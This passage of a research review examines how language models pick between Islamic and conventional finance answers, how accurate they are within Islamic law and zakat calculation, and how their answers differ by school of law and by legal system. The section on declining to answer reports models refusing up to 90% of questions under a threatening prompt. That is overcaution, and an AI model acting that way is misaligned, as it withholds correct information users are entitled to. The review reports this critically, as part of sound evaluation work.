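- **Islamic Fake Rate** = incorrect Islamic answers ÷ all Islamic answers

Gemma-3-27B, the largest of the open-weight models, had an Islamic activation of 0.964 and an Islamic Fake Rate of 0.570 in English when the cue was "I want a Shariah-compliant option". So about 293 of its 304 answers were Islamic (0.964 × 304), and about 167 of those were wrong (0.570 × 293). Only about 126 answers, or 41%, gave the customer a correct Islamic rule.

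A test with only two options, one for each framework, would have recorded 293 successes out of 304. That result would have shown that the model understood the request, but not that most of the resulting advice was false.

The request raised the number of correct Islamic answers Gemma gave from 8 to 126, and the number of incorrect ones from 4 to 167. A customer who checks the answer with a bank may be better off with the request, but one who acts on the answer directly may not be.

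The Knowledge Rate gives a bleaker picture, because it also counts the correct conventional answers that the request displaced. Elbadry and colleagues published the full counts for Gemma's answers to 48 questions about securities and partnerships:

| | Correct Islamic | Incorrect Islamic | Correct conventional | Incorrect conventional | Knowledge Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 1 | 1 | 42 | 4 | 43/48 = 90% |
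| Shariah request | 17 | 29 | 2 | 0 | 19/48 = 40% |

Elbadry and colleagues divide the change in Knowledge Rate by the change in Islamic activation and call the result the trap coefficient. Here Gemma gave 44 more Islamic answers and 24 fewer correct ones, so its coefficient is −24/44, or about −0.55. For every ten additional Islamic answers, Gemma gave five or six fewer correct ones.

Under the Knowledge Rate, a correct conventional answer gets full credit even when the customer has asked for a Shariah-compliant product. Elbadry and colleagues chose this deliberately because they did not want to judge which framework anyone should receive. A lower Knowledge Rate therefore does not necessarily mean that the answers are less useful. For the customer who made the request, the number of usable answers rose from 1 to 17.

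### What models choose without a cue

In English, eleven of the twelve models preferred the conventional answers when nothing indicated a framework. The exception was Claude Opus 4.5, which chose an Islamic answer 84% of the time. All figures are percentages:

| Model | Islamic activation, no cue, English | Islamic activation, no cue, Arabic | Islamic activation, Shariah request, English | Islamic Fake Rate, Shariah request, English |
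|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.1 | 93.6 | 99.0 | 7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.3 | 82.2 | 98.0 | 11.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.1 | 62.2 | 98.7 | 5.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 3.9 | 17.1 | 96.4 | 57.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.2 | 29.6 | 97.0 | 66.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 9.2 | 26.0 | 91.4 | 68.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 12.5 | 17.1 | 70.4 | 79.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.6 | 15.5 | 84.2 | 68.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.3 | 26.3 | 62.5 | 75.3 |
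| ALLaM-7B (Arabic) | 15.8 | 33.9 | 73.7 | 56.7 |
| Fanar-9B (Arabic) | 12.8 | 28.9 | 76.6 | 60.3 |
| SILMA-9B (Arabic) | 18.1 | 26.3 | 89.8 | 70.0 |

The language of the question mattered here too. All twelve models chose Islamic answers more often in Arabic than in English, and all three frontier models chose them for more than half of the Arabic questions. The conventional default therefore holds for English questions and for smaller models. Even the three Arabic-centred models chose the conventional framework for about two thirds or more of the Arabic questions.

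The high figure for Opus may partly reflect where the questions came from. All 304 were first written about the AAOIFI standards, and specialists found conventional answers for them afterwards. Even with every religious term removed, a scenario can still point to Islamic finance, for example when it is about who bears the risk before a bank hands over goods. If a capable model detects such clues, the Islamic answer is a reasonable choice, and the same model might choose conventional answers more often on ordinary customers' questions.

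The default also varied by topic. Elbadry and colleagues contrast topics where Islamic products have well-known names with topics where the frameworks differ only in institutional rules. Activation in the first group was 40% for *qard* (interest-free loans) and for *sukuk* (certificates of ownership in an asset, often called Islamic bonds), and 21% for gold trading and for *mudaraba* (a partnership between an investor and a manager). In the second group, it was 17% for guarantees, 13% for insolvency, 8% for arbitration and 5% for letters of credit. They conclude that models have learned Islamic finance as a vocabulary of products and not as a system of rules.

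The contrast is less clear than it looks. Average activation over all questions and models was about 20%, so gold trading and mudaraba are close to average. Only qard and sukuk stand out, and they have 17 questions between them. Opus could also account for the whole arbitration average of 8%, since the average for the twelve models would be 8% if Opus alone chose the Islamic answer to every arbitration question.

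The Shariah request raised activation to at least 77% on each of these topics. Elbadry and colleagues take this as evidence that the models already had the knowledge. But activation also counts incorrect answers, so the increase shows only that models can recognize an Islamic-sounding option.

### Which cues change the framework

The next table gives the average change in Islamic activation in English, in percentage points. The neutral placeholder changed individual models' activation by about 2.4 points on average, so changes of that size mean little.

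| Cue | Change |
|---|---|
| Wants a Shariah-compliant option | +66 |
| Works at an Islamic bank | +62 |
| "I am a Muslim." | +49 |
| Works at an Islamic charity or a mosque | +32 |
| Has just paid zakat | +30 |
| Mentions Ramadan or the hajj | +27 |
| Man's name meaning "servant of God", such as Abdulrahman | +13 |
| Man's name from the Prophet's life, such as Muhammad | +11 |
| Trades commodities or farms wheat | +1 |
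| Works at a hedge fund or pension fund | −2 |
| Works at a conventional bank | −5 |
| Mentions an inheritance (man / woman) | −8 / −11 |
| "I follow no religion." | −11 |

The word "Islamic" and a stated religion had the largest effects after the direct request. Mentioning a religious practice without stating a religion had more than half the effect of "I am a Muslim".

Elbadry and colleagues expected the fund employee and the inheritance to work as strong Islamic cues, because institutional investors are important in Islamic finance and Islamic law sets out heirs' shares in detail. Neither cue worked, and the researchers conclude that models respond to identity words but not to the structure of the financial system. That criticism seems unfair for the fund employee. The cue is only that the person works at a hedge fund or pension fund, and most such funds are conventional, so ignoring it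 may be the right response. The inheritance result is also weak, because the change was not statistically significant in any single model.

Without a cue, the nine open-weight models chose Islamic answers only about 10% of the time, so cues that pointed to conventional finance could lower that share by at most about 10 points. This limit may explain why those cues had small effects, which Elbadry and colleagues read as a sign that the conventional default is hard to move. Averaged over all twelve models, the cue "I follow no religion" still cut the share of Islamic answers by more than half.

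Some cues pushed models in the wrong direction. Christian Arab men's names, such as Boutros, raised Islamic activation by 5 points, close to the 6 points for common Muslim men's names and the 4 points for Arab men's names with no religious meaning. Some models therefore seem to treat an Arab name as weak evidence of a preference for Islamic finance. Christian Arab women's names had almost no effect, perhaps because the names used, such as Caroline and Veronica, are also common in Europe.

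The direct statement "I am a Christian" divided the models more sharply, lowering Islamic activation by 14 points in the frontier models but raising it by 22 points in the two larger open-weight models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen2.5-14B. This is possibly because only the Islamic options mention religion, so a model that matches words in the question to words in the options will choose them whichever faith the customer names.

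### Cities and stated identities

Six of the cues named only a city. In this table, the third column adds each change to the 20% average without a cue. The result is approximate because some questions did not appear with every cue. The last column gives the share of Islamic banking that Elbadry and colleagues report for each country.

| City | Change in activation | Resulting activation | Islamic share of banking |
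|---|---|---|---|
| Tehran | +22 | 42% | 100% |
| Riyadh | +24 | 45% | 75% |
| Cairo | +16 | 36% | 5% |
| Karachi | +15 | 36% | 19% |
| Kuala Lumpur | +9 | 30% | 33% |
| London | −3 | 17% | 0.1% |

The models did not distinguish Iran, where the law requires all banking to be Islamic, from Saudi Arabia, where it does not. Cairo had a larger effect than Kuala Lumpur, although Islamic banking has a far larger share of the market in Malaysia than in Egypt. This suggests that the models associate the cities more with a religion or region than with a banking system.

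Elbadry and colleagues go further and say that models follow one rule, which is to choose the Islamic framework in a Muslim-majority country whatever the customer's identity. The averages don't support a rule that strong, because the models chose conventional answers for more than half of the questions from Riyadh.

The researchers did find that a Gulf location outweighed a conflicting identity. Combined with a Gulf city, a Western name gave a net increase of 17 points, and a statement of no religion gave 13. They describe this as location overriding identity. For the non-religious customer, however, the separate effects of the city (+24) and having no religion (−11) add up to almost exactly the combined result (+13). The statement of no religion therefore still affected the models' answers, reducing the effect of the city by about half.

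The city a customer says they live in is only weak evidence of whether they want Islamic or conventional finance. In Bahrain, Islamic banks held 26.4% of banking assets at the end of 2025, according to the Central Bank of Bahrain (2026). In Pakistan, the share was 23.7% in June 2026, according to the State Bank of Pakistan's *Islamic Banking Bulletin* (2026). These shares measure assets, not customers, but they show that many people in Muslim-majority countries use conventional banks.

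### Frontier models and smaller models

After the Shariah request, Islamic Fake Rates in English were 6% to 11% for the frontier models and 57% to 79% for the open-weight models. Among the open-weight models, larger size and a focus on Arabic each helped only a little. ALLaM-7B matched Gemma-3-27B, which is almost four times its size, but SILMA-9B did no better than general models of similar size. The request improved all three Arabic-centred models only on Arabic questions about the exchange of gold and pledged assets, where their fake rates fell by about 16 points. Elbadry and colleagues attribute this to how thoroughly the AAOIFI standards cover gold, but did not test this explanation.

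On control questions with no distinct Islamic answer, the groups of open-weight models still answered 80% to 85% correctly, so they understood finance in general. On control questions that only Islamic law answers, 52% to 58% of their Islamic answers were wrong, so competition from a conventional answer can't be the main reason for the errors.

The cue also seems to have had little effect on accuracy within the Islamic framework. The open-weight models' fake rate stayed between 52% and 68% across eight quite different cues. The type of model explained 72% of the variation in fake rates, while the type of cue explained less than 3%. The cue mainly affected how often a model used the Islamic framework, and therefore how often its weakness there showed.

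It is harder to tell whether the Shariah request made any particular model less accurate. Gemma's fake rate rose from 33% to 57%, but the first figure comes from only 12 answers. Llama-3.1-8B gave only 10 Islamic answers without a cue, and 6 were wrong. These small samples also cover only questions on which the model chose the Islamic framework unprompted, and those questions may have been unusually easy or hard.

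*Counterfactual Cultural Cues Reduce Medical QA Accuracy in LLMs* (Rezaei and Shakeri, 2026) gives some idea of how much harm a cultural cue can do on its own. It tests models on 150 medical exam questions with details about the patient's culture added, and a clinician confirmed that these details did not change any of the correct answers. One of the three groups was Middle-Eastern Muslim patients. When a question included both an identity and a related cultural detail, accuracy fell by up to 3 to 7 percentage points. In finance, the cue can change which answer the customer needs, so the large fall in Gemma's Knowledge Rate comes mostly from moving to rules the model handles badly.

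### Why the wrong answers were so attractive

A model that recognized the Islamic options but had learned nothing about the rules would have to guess between two of them, so its fake rate would be about 50%. In English, all nine open-weight models had higher fake rates than that after the Shariah request. A lack of knowledge alone can't explain this, so something about the wrong answers must have made the models more likely to choose them.

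Sonnet was instructed to write fake answers that would fool a model relying on familiar terminology, so the fake rate measures how well a model resists convincing errors. A model that wrote its own answers might make fewer mistakes, or different ones. The 57% error rate reported for Gemma's Islamic answers may therefore not apply to its ordinary advice on Islamic finance.

The results may also depend on who wrote the options. Sonnet wrote both conventional options, but only the incorrect Islamic one. The correct Islamic answer came from SAHM, where Gemini 2.5 Pro had drafted it and specialists corrected it. If models prefer Sonnet's style, this would raise the error rate in the Islamic framework but not in the conventional one.

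*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) finds that models sometimes favour their own incorrect answers, mainly on tasks they perform badly. Among the frontier models, Sonnet had the highest fake rate, and Gemini 3 Flash, from the family that drafted the correct answers, had the lowest. A preference for answers from a model's own family would produce this pattern, but the gap is under 6 points and may reflect differences in what the models know.

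Elbadry and colleagues checked for this problem by having GPT-4o write new options for 50 of the questions. Each model's fake rate stayed within 3 points of the original, so the result does not depend on Sonnet in particular. But the correct Islamic answers presumably stayed the same, so the result could still depend on the difference between text a model has just written and text specialists have corrected. In a better check, specialists would write or edit all four options.

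The two sets of wrong answers also differed in quality. Weak models should choose a good wrong answer more often than strong models do. By Elbadry and colleagues' criterion, 95% of the conventional wrong answers they analysed met this standard, against 73% of the Islamic ones. Some of the Islamic wrong answers may therefore be ambiguous, or wrong in ways that even a capable model would miss. These differences do not account for the gap between frontier and open-weight models, because all the models were given the same options.

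### Do models favour the framework they know better?

Elbadry and colleagues propose, but did not test, the competence-conditioned routing hypothesis, which holds that a model may default to the framework in which it is more accurate. If so, the conventional default would be a sensible response to limited knowledge, and better training on Islamic finance should shift it without any separate effort.

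The figures published by Elbadry and colleagues allow a rough test of whether models that know more about Islamic finance choose it more often. Across the twelve models, those with lower Islamic Fake Rates after the Shariah request tended to choose Islamic answers more often without a cue, with a correlation of about −0.80. But this comes almost entirely from the difference between the three frontier models and the rest. Elbadry and colleagues calculated the correlation themselves for eight open-weight models and found no relationship (−0.01).

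The three frontier models don't fit the hypothesis well either. If competence determined the default, Gemini should have the strongest Islamic default. It had the lowest fake rate and scored highest on the AAOIFI questions in *SAHM*, where models wrote their own answers, with 9.2 out of 10 against 8.3 for Sonnet and 8.0 for Opus. But in English, Opus chose Islamic answers twice as often as Gemini and three times as often as Sonnet, although Opus and Sonnet had similar fake rates.

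Sonnet is the clearest counterexample. Moving from English to Arabic changed its default, raising its Islamic activation from 28% to 82%. Its accuracy within the Islamic framework barely changed, since its fake rate without a cue stayed at about 8%.

Models may instead know the rules of several frameworks but use the less common ones only when something in the question points to them. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* gives a simple example. When asked in Japanese what colour pumpkins are, GPT-4o answered orange, but it answered green when the question mentioned Japan, where most pumpkins are green. In the same study, adding a single local word, such as the name of a dish or a currency, greatly narrowed the gap between questions that stated a country and those that didn't.

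This fits the frontier models in the finance test, since Sonnet and Gemini gave mostly correct Islamic answers when asked for them. It fits the smaller models less well, since their answers were mostly wrong even then. Elbadry and colleagues' experiments on the internals of eight open-weight models address whether the correct rule is missing or merely suppressed. Competence may still play a role. A proper test would be to train one model on Islamic finance, confirm that its accuracy had improved, and check whether its default had changed.

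### Limits of the format

In a multiple-choice test, a model can't ask which kind of contract the person has, compare the frameworks, or say which one it is assuming, though these would be among the most useful responses to a real customer. Opus's 84% and Gemma's 4% are shares of forced choices, like the answers Wang and Suresh collected under their single-answer rule. They may overstate how firmly either model would commit to one framework in conversation.

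The order of the options may also affect the results. Models often choose an answer for its letter or position, a problem that *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (2025) reviews. Four options can appear in 24 orders, but each question in the finance test used only one. In Arabic, Llama-3.1-8B chose the correct Islamic answer 53% of the time when it was option B and less than 1% of the time when it was anywhere else, so we can learn very little about Islamic finance from its Arabic results. Even Sonnet's figure in English varied from 34% to 51% depending on where the correct Islamic answer appeared. Elbadry and colleagues shuffled the options, which should balance the positions overall, and they plan to test all 24 orders.

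They also did not systematically reword their prompts. Two of their cues each combined an Arab name, a Gulf location and a Christian faith, yet one raised Islamic activation by 22 points and the other by 12. Research on cultural values suggests that such differences are common. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) found that reversing the order of a survey's answer scale significantly changed every model's responses.

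Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, compared such noise with the differences between models. They asked twelve models ten questions about values, varying the random seed and the wording. In 49 of 117 combinations of model and question (42%), the variation within one model was larger than the typical difference between models. Models may be less stable on values than on financial rules. The effect of the Shariah request is far too large for rewording to explain, but the ranking of names whose results differ by a few points is much less reliable.

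Religious cues also affect open-ended advice. In *When Personalization Becomes Bias*, Khan, Umer and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok to advise clients about shares, a house and life insurance. The prompts gave the adviser and the client each a religion (Christian, Muslim or Hindu) or none. There were 16 pairings and 432 responses. The researchers classed only 12% to 18% of the responses as free of religious bias, and advice to clients with no religion often appealed to the adviser's faith.

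The prompts in that experiment mentioned religion for no obvious reason, which may have made models more likely to use it. The experiment examined tone and framing, not whether the recommendation changed or was accurate. Its result makes it more likely that the cues in the finance test would affect answers outside multiple choice, but it can't show whether the error rates would be similar.

Dividing finance into two frameworks is a simplification. Islamic finance had about $4.4 trillion in assets in 2025, according to the *Islamic Financial Stability Report 2026* (2026) by the IFSB, an international body that sets standards for the industry. The IFSB warns that hybrid products, which reproduce the features of conventional credit, now dominate Islamic banking in some countries. The finance test left out questions on which both frameworks led to the same outcome, so it provides little evidence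 about these products. It also treats the AAOIFI text as the correct Islamic answer everywhere, although some countries' rules differ from it.

Finally, the test has no correct answer for which framework a customer should get. Names, cities and religions don't determine it, and only one of the fifty cues, the request for a Shariah-compliant option, is a stated preference.

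## How well models know Islamic finance and law

A model that picks the right framework still has to get its rules right. Several tests measure knowledge of these rules, but they name the framework, so their scores don't show which one the model would choose on its own.

### Rulings on finance

*SAHM* (April 2026) contains the AAOIFI questions that the finance test drew on, as well as 2,000 Arabic questions based on fatwas (scholars' answers to questions from the public) from official websites in seven Arab countries. Twenty models answered the fatwa questions twice, once by choosing among four options and once in their own words. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the written answers from 0 to 10, and its grades on a sample of 200 correlated at 0.92 with experts' grades. Newer models have since superseded the frontier models used in this test and the others below.

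| Model | Fatwas, multiple choice (%) | Fatwas, written (0–10) | AAOIFI standards, written (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.9 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| GPT-5 | 90.8 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 91.8 | 8.8 | 8.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.2 | 7.6 | 8.3 |
| GPT-4o | 87.7 | 6.5 | 6.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 80.7 | 5.2 | 6.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 84.9 | 4.8 | 3.7 |
| Fanar-1-9B (Arabic) | 74.5 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
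| ALLaM-7B (Arabic) | 74.4 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| Jais-2-8B (Arabic) | 66.1 | 2.5 | 4.2 |
| SILMA-9B (Arabic) | 62.6 | 2.1 | 3.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 66.6 | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.0 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.1 | 1.4 | 2.5 |

Elbadry and colleagues conclude that recognizing a correct ruling and writing one are different skills. The stronger evidence for this comes from Llama-3.1-70B, which chose the right option almost as often as GPT-4o but scored far lower on written answers, especially on the AAOIFI standards. The frontier models are weak evidence because their scores, 92% and 8.8 out of 10, are on different scales and are both high.

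Gemini 3 Flash scored highest on both written sets. Google also made the model that graded the answers and the one that drafted the reference answers, so a shared style may have raised Gemini's scores. On the multiple-choice questions, which need no grading model, Gemini was slightly behind Opus and GPT-5.

Two annotators also sorted 500 wrong answers from across the benchmark, including its accounting questions. Misunderstood concepts and wrong rulings made up 58.5% of the errors, invented evidence 11.4%, and arithmetic mistakes only 0.3%. When a model gave a wrong figure, it had usually used the wrong calculation.

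### A zakat calculation

Zakat is an example of how this can happen. A Muslim owes it each year on wealth that reaches a threshold, the *nisab*, which is the value of a fixed weight of gold or silver. Suppose the gold threshold is 10,000, and a shopkeeper has 8,000 in savings, 3,000 in goods for sale and a personal car worth 9,000.

| Step | Correct | Possible error | Result of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
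| Find the threshold | 10,000 | Uses an outdated gold price and gets 12,000 | Owes nothing |
| Count the assets | 8,000 + 3,000 = 11,000 | Adds the car, for a total of 20,000 | Owes 500 |
| Check the time | The wealth has stayed above the threshold for a lunar year | Waits for a Gregorian year | Pays about 11 days late |
| Apply the rate | 2.5% × 11,000 = 275 | Charges only the 1,000 above the threshold | Owes 25 |

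The last error is to treat the threshold like the tax-free allowance in an income tax. A model that made it would be applying a conventional rule to an Islamic calculation, even though the framework was named in the question. The choice of metal can also change the answer, because at recent prices the silver threshold is much lower than the gold one. Someone with savings of 5,000 might owe 125 under the silver threshold and nothing under the gold one.

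*Can LLMs Compute Zakat?* introduces a benchmark for calculations in Islamic finance and inheritance law. It has 129 templates based on AAOIFI rules, of which 50 concern zakat, 31 inheritance and the rest financial contracts. Filling each template with 50 sets of numbers in six languages (English, Arabic, Indonesian, Urdu, Hindi and Kazakh) produces 38,700 questions. Each comes with a program that can check the individual steps as well as the final answer. The most common errors among the eight models tested included confusing the Islamic and Gregorian calendars, using the wrong threshold and giving heirs the wrong shares.

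The scores are puzzling. MetaMath-7B and WizardMath-7B, two small models from 2023 that specialize in mathematics, scored 62.4% and 61.2%, well ahead of much larger frontier and finance models. The average on yes-or-no questions was 23.4%, which ignorance alone can't explain because random guessing would score about 50%. The checking program may have rejected answers in an unexpected format, which could also have lowered the larger models' scores.

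Large models did better on other tests. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence in Zakat Calculation* reports that the systems were highly accurate on standard cases but had difficulty with newer assets, such as cryptocurrency, on which they had no scholarly ruling to follow. In *Assessing Large Language Models on Islamic Legal Reasoning*, Bouchekif, Rashwani and colleagues found that o3 and Gemini 2.5 correctly answered more than 90% of 1,000 multiple-choice questions on inheritance.

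### Exact conditions in legal texts

*IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 718 questions about 38 legal texts from seven Sunni and Shia schools of law. The prompts generally named the book, and some asked about a particular page without supplying its text. When the prompts included worked examples, overall scores ranged from 31.0% for Llama 3.1 8B to 67.7% for GPT-5. The examples changed each model's score by about four points at most, raising five scores and lowering four.

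The overall score is a plain average of 13 tasks, so a task with five questions counts as much as one with 267. One more correct answer among those five would add about 1.5 points to a model's score. GPT-5's lead over Claude Sonnet 4.5 is only 2 points, so their order means little. The results for individual tasks are more useful. These are the percentages of fully correct answers for some of the larger tasks:

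| Task | Questions | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State whether a book covers a topic | 267 | 94 | 91 | 93 |
| Explain the reason for a rule | 63 | 78 | 75 | 71 |
| State what an article of a legal code implies | 57 | 58 | 56 | 53 |
| List the conditions for a contract or ruling | 34 | 47 | 38 | 35 |

All three models were much better at explaining a rule than at listing its exact conditions. Part of the difference comes from the grading, which did not count a list as correct if it missed an item. Invented content was a bigger problem than omissions. Of Sonnet's 34 answers about conditions, 13 were correct, 5 were wrong and 16 were partly correct, and 11 of those 16 contained something invented. A customer relying on such a list could easily miss a real requirement or worry about one that doesn't exist.

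Some questions contained a deliberate mistake. In a *salam* contract, the buyer pays now for goods that the seller delivers later. Abu Hanifa, the founder of the Hanafi school, required the contract to state six details. One question said he required eight, and Llama 4 Maverick listed eight. Of 51 such questions, Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro each accepted the mistake in 4, GPT-5 in 9 and GPT-OSS-120B in 44. However, 45 of the 51 concerned the author, school or date of a book, so the results are weaker evidence of how models would respond to a customer's mistaken belief about a contract.

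### Arabic questions and Arabic-centred models

Models don't consistently do better in Arabic, although it is the language of the classical sources. For *Sacred or Synthetic?*, Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues (2025) created FiqhQA, a set of 120 questions, mostly about worship. Each question is in Arabic and English, with a separate answer for each of the four main Sunni schools, which makes 960 question-answer pairs. The prompt named the school. All six models gave fully correct answers more often in English than in Arabic. GPT-4o did so for 46% of questions in English and 28% in Arabic, and ALLaM-7B for 24% in English and 9% in Arabic.

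Most of GPT-4o's loss was a shift from fully to partly correct answers. Its share of completely wrong answers rose only slightly, from 17% in English to 19% in Arabic. GPT-4o also drafted the test questions from an Arabic encyclopedia, translated them into English and graded the answers. People checked the questions, the translations and a sample of the grades, but the human graders agreed with each other less often in Arabic.

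*IslamTrust* (2025) found the opposite pattern, with the best model scoring 71.4% in Arabic and 61.6% in English. It tests whether Arabic-focused models' answers match ethical principles shared by the Sunni schools. The test has 406 multiple-choice questions, according to *IslamTrust Project Presented at MusIML Workshop Co-located With NeurIPS 2025* (2025), a notice from ELTE, the Budapest university where some of the team work.

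Translation may explain some of the disagreement. *ShariaBench* (Togmanov, 2026), a master's thesis on Islamic finance in six languages, compared translated questions with questions originally written in each language. The native questions were harder, and the ranking of models reversed between the two sets. Togmanov concludes that translation inflates scores, especially those of open-weight models. FiqhQA's English questions were translations, so translation could have raised its English scores. Small mathematical models beat larger general ones on *ShariaBench*'s calculation templates. These templates closely resemble those in *Can LLMs Compute Zakat?*, so the two results may not be independent.

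Training focused on Arabic seems to help among small models. On *SAHM*'s AAOIFI questions, ALLaM-7B and Fanar-1-9B scored about 5 out of 10, compared with 2.5 to 4.2 for general models of similar size. SILMA-9B and Jais-2-8B did no better than those general models, and all four were well behind the frontier models. On the inheritance test by Bouchekif and colleagues, ALLaM and Fanar scored below 50%.

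Larger Arabic-centred models do not necessarily do better on Islamic law. *IslamicMMLU* (Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on 3,200 multiple-choice questions in Arabic. Jais-2-70B scored 64.4%, no better than ALLaM-7B, which is a tenth of its size, while Gemini 3 Flash scored 89.1%. The best Arabic-centred system was Fanar-Sadiq, which looks up Islamic texts before answering and scored 77.4%.

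*Jais 3* (2026), which describes a newer Arabic-centred model, used three frontier models to review the test questions that strong models got wrong, then removed those with faulty wording, options or answer keys from its 15 benchmark sets. Some of the errors recorded for models on older Arabic tests may therefore have been due to faulty questions.

### Schools of law as defaults

Even when a question specifies Islamic law, the answer can depend on the school. Sunni law has four main schools (Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali), which recognize one another as valid but differ on some rulings. If the shopkeeper in the zakat example also wears gold jewellery worth 4,000, the Hanafi school traditionally counts it, and she owes 375. Most scholars in the other schools exempt jewellery for personal use, so under their rule she owes 275. A model that answers only "275" has assumed a school without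 saying so. *Fanar-Sadiq* (Abbas, Ouzzani and colleagues, 2026) describes a zakat calculator that applies different rules for different schools.

FiqhQA shows how accuracy varies when the question does name the school. These are the percentages of fully correct answers from its three strongest models:

| Model | Language | Hanafi | Maliki | Shafi'i | Hanbali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | English | 56 | 37 | 41 | 49 |
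| Gemini 2.0 Flash | English | 50 | 34 | 36 | 42 |
| Fanar | English | 35 | 35 | 42 | 35 |
| GPT-4o | Arabic | 30 | 26 | 29 | 28 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Arabic | 31 | 17 | 28 | 26 |
| Fanar | Arabic | 31 | 23 | 28 | 29 |

Atif and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o does best on Hanafi law because websites such as IslamQA.org have more material on it than on the other schools. They describe this advantage as particular to GPT-4o, but Gemini's is nearly as large. The reference answers may also have contributed to the higher Hanafi scores. The researchers knew the Hanafi school best and corrected several of its entries, so the answers for the other schools may contain more errors.

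Maliki law, which predominates in North and West Africa, had the lowest or joint-lowest score in every row. But this may not hold beyond FiqhQA. On *IslamicMMLU*'s Arabic questions, GPT-4o scored 77% for Maliki law and 76% for Hanafi law, and did best on Hanbali law, at 84%.

To find out which school a model assumes, Abdelaal and colleagues wrote 800 more questions that don't name a school. Each of the four options is the ruling of a different school, so all are valid. A model with no preference should choose each school about 25% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash came close to this. GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali ruling 35.6% of the time, and the Arabic-centred models chose the Hanafi ruling 32% to 33% of the time.

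After correcting for testing 26 models at once, Abdelaal and colleagues found a statistically significant preference for one school of Islamic law only in Claude Opus 4.5. But their figures are inconsistent. Their test uses chi-squared, which measures how far the choices depart from an even split, and Opus's value was 16.06. If GPT-5.1 chose one school for 35.6% of 800 questions, its value would be at least 48. Perhaps the calculation used far fewer than 800 answers. Until this inconsistency is resolved, it is unclear which models favour a school. The researchers explain the Hanafi preference by saying that Hanafi law predominates in the Gulf, but this is also doubtful, since the Hanbali school is the main one in Saudi Arabia and Qatar.

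An even split is not necessarily good for users either. Someone who follows the Maliki school would get the Maliki option only a quarter of the time, the same as with random guessing. Different options can also give the same practical answer. In one example, a previously married woman wants to marry without a guardian, which only the Hanafi option allows, so she would get a no from an evenly balanced model three times in four.

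Open-ended answers can omit differences between schools. *AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research* (2026) examines answers from several AI systems and finds that the systems mentioned school-specific exceptions to fasting less often than other points. A user whose school recognizes such an exception might never learn of it.

### Declining to answer

Atif and colleagues tested whether models would say when they didn't know a ruling, using a tenth of their questions and a prompt that told models to admit any doubt "or you will go to jail". In Arabic, Gemini 2.0 Flash declined to answer 90% of the questions and got about 1% wrong. In English, it declined 20% and got 40% wrong, while GPT-4o declined none and got about 45% wrong.

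A stricter version of the warning did not reliably make models more cautious. With the stricter version, Fanar declined 84% of the Arabic questions. It declined only 4% of the English ones, down from 25% with the milder version, and got 54% of them wrong. Each language had only 48 questions, so small differences mean little, but gaps this large suggest that caution depended heavily on the language.

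A model that declines 90% of questions withholds a good deal of useful information, because without the warning, 26% of Gemini's Arabic answers were fully correct and another 51% were partly correct. Models rarely decline without such pressure. In *IslamicLegalBench*, no model declined more than 4% of questions on average. For financial questions, Atif and colleagues argue that a competent system should do more than decline, by noticing what the question leaves out and asking for it.

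### Falling back on another framework

*IslamTrust* suggests that models tend to fall back on general or non-Islamic knowledge when a prompt is ambiguous. This fits the conventional default that most models showed on English finance questions. It is weaker evidence than those results, though, because the paper offers it as one explanation for low scores, alongside gaps in the training data. Asking the same questions with and without an explicit Islamic framework would test it directly.

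A model can also switch frameworks even when the question names one. In *Ethical AI in Islamic Studies*, Holm asked four AI tools whether Islamic law permits non-Muslims in a Muslim-majority country to drink alcohol. Le Chat, from the French company Mistral, replied that it depends on national law. That might be the most useful answer for someone who lives there, but it describes state law rather than Islamic law. It is also a single answer from a test with only three questions.

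## The same facts under different legal systems

Legal systems can reach different conclusions about the same facts. Researchers can therefore test whether a model distinguishes between legal systems by keeping the facts of a dispute the same and changing only the language or the country.

An early experiment of this kind, by Engel in 2024, concerns a wedding caterer who agrees in February to supply 200 guinea fowl menus in May for €90 each. Bird flu breaks out in April, the authorities ban deliveries of domestic poultry, and foreign poultry becomes more expensive. The caterer refuses to perform the contract unless the customer pays €120.

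Engel gave GPT-3.5 this story in German, English, French and Italian, without saying which country's law applied. In one set of instructions, Engel asked the model to guess how a court would decide. In the other three, Engel asked whether the customer could be expected to accept the change, whether the change would be fair, or whether it would be just. Engel collected 100 yes-or-no answers for each combination of language and instructions, or 1,600 in all.

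When the instructions mentioned a court, the model predicted in more than two thirds of its German answers that the court would adjust the contract. It predicted this in about half of the English answers, just over a third of the French ones and almost none of the Italian ones. The difference between English and French was not statistically significant.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. Engel chose GPT-3.5 because he wanted answers that varied the way people's do, and the newer GPT-4 and GPT-4o gave much more uniform answers.

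### Law or social attitudes?

Engel offers two explanations. One is that the model had learned real differences between national laws. The German civil code allows a contract to be amended when circumstances have changed significantly and a party can't reasonably be expected to stick to it. French law traditionally held parties to their contracts, and only a 2016 reform let them ask to renegotiate when an unforeseeable change makes performance excessively onerous. Engel suggests the model may have learned mostly from older French texts. The Italian provision he quotes lets the burdened party ask to end the contract rather than amend it, so a model that had learned the provision could reasonably answer that a court would not adjust the price.

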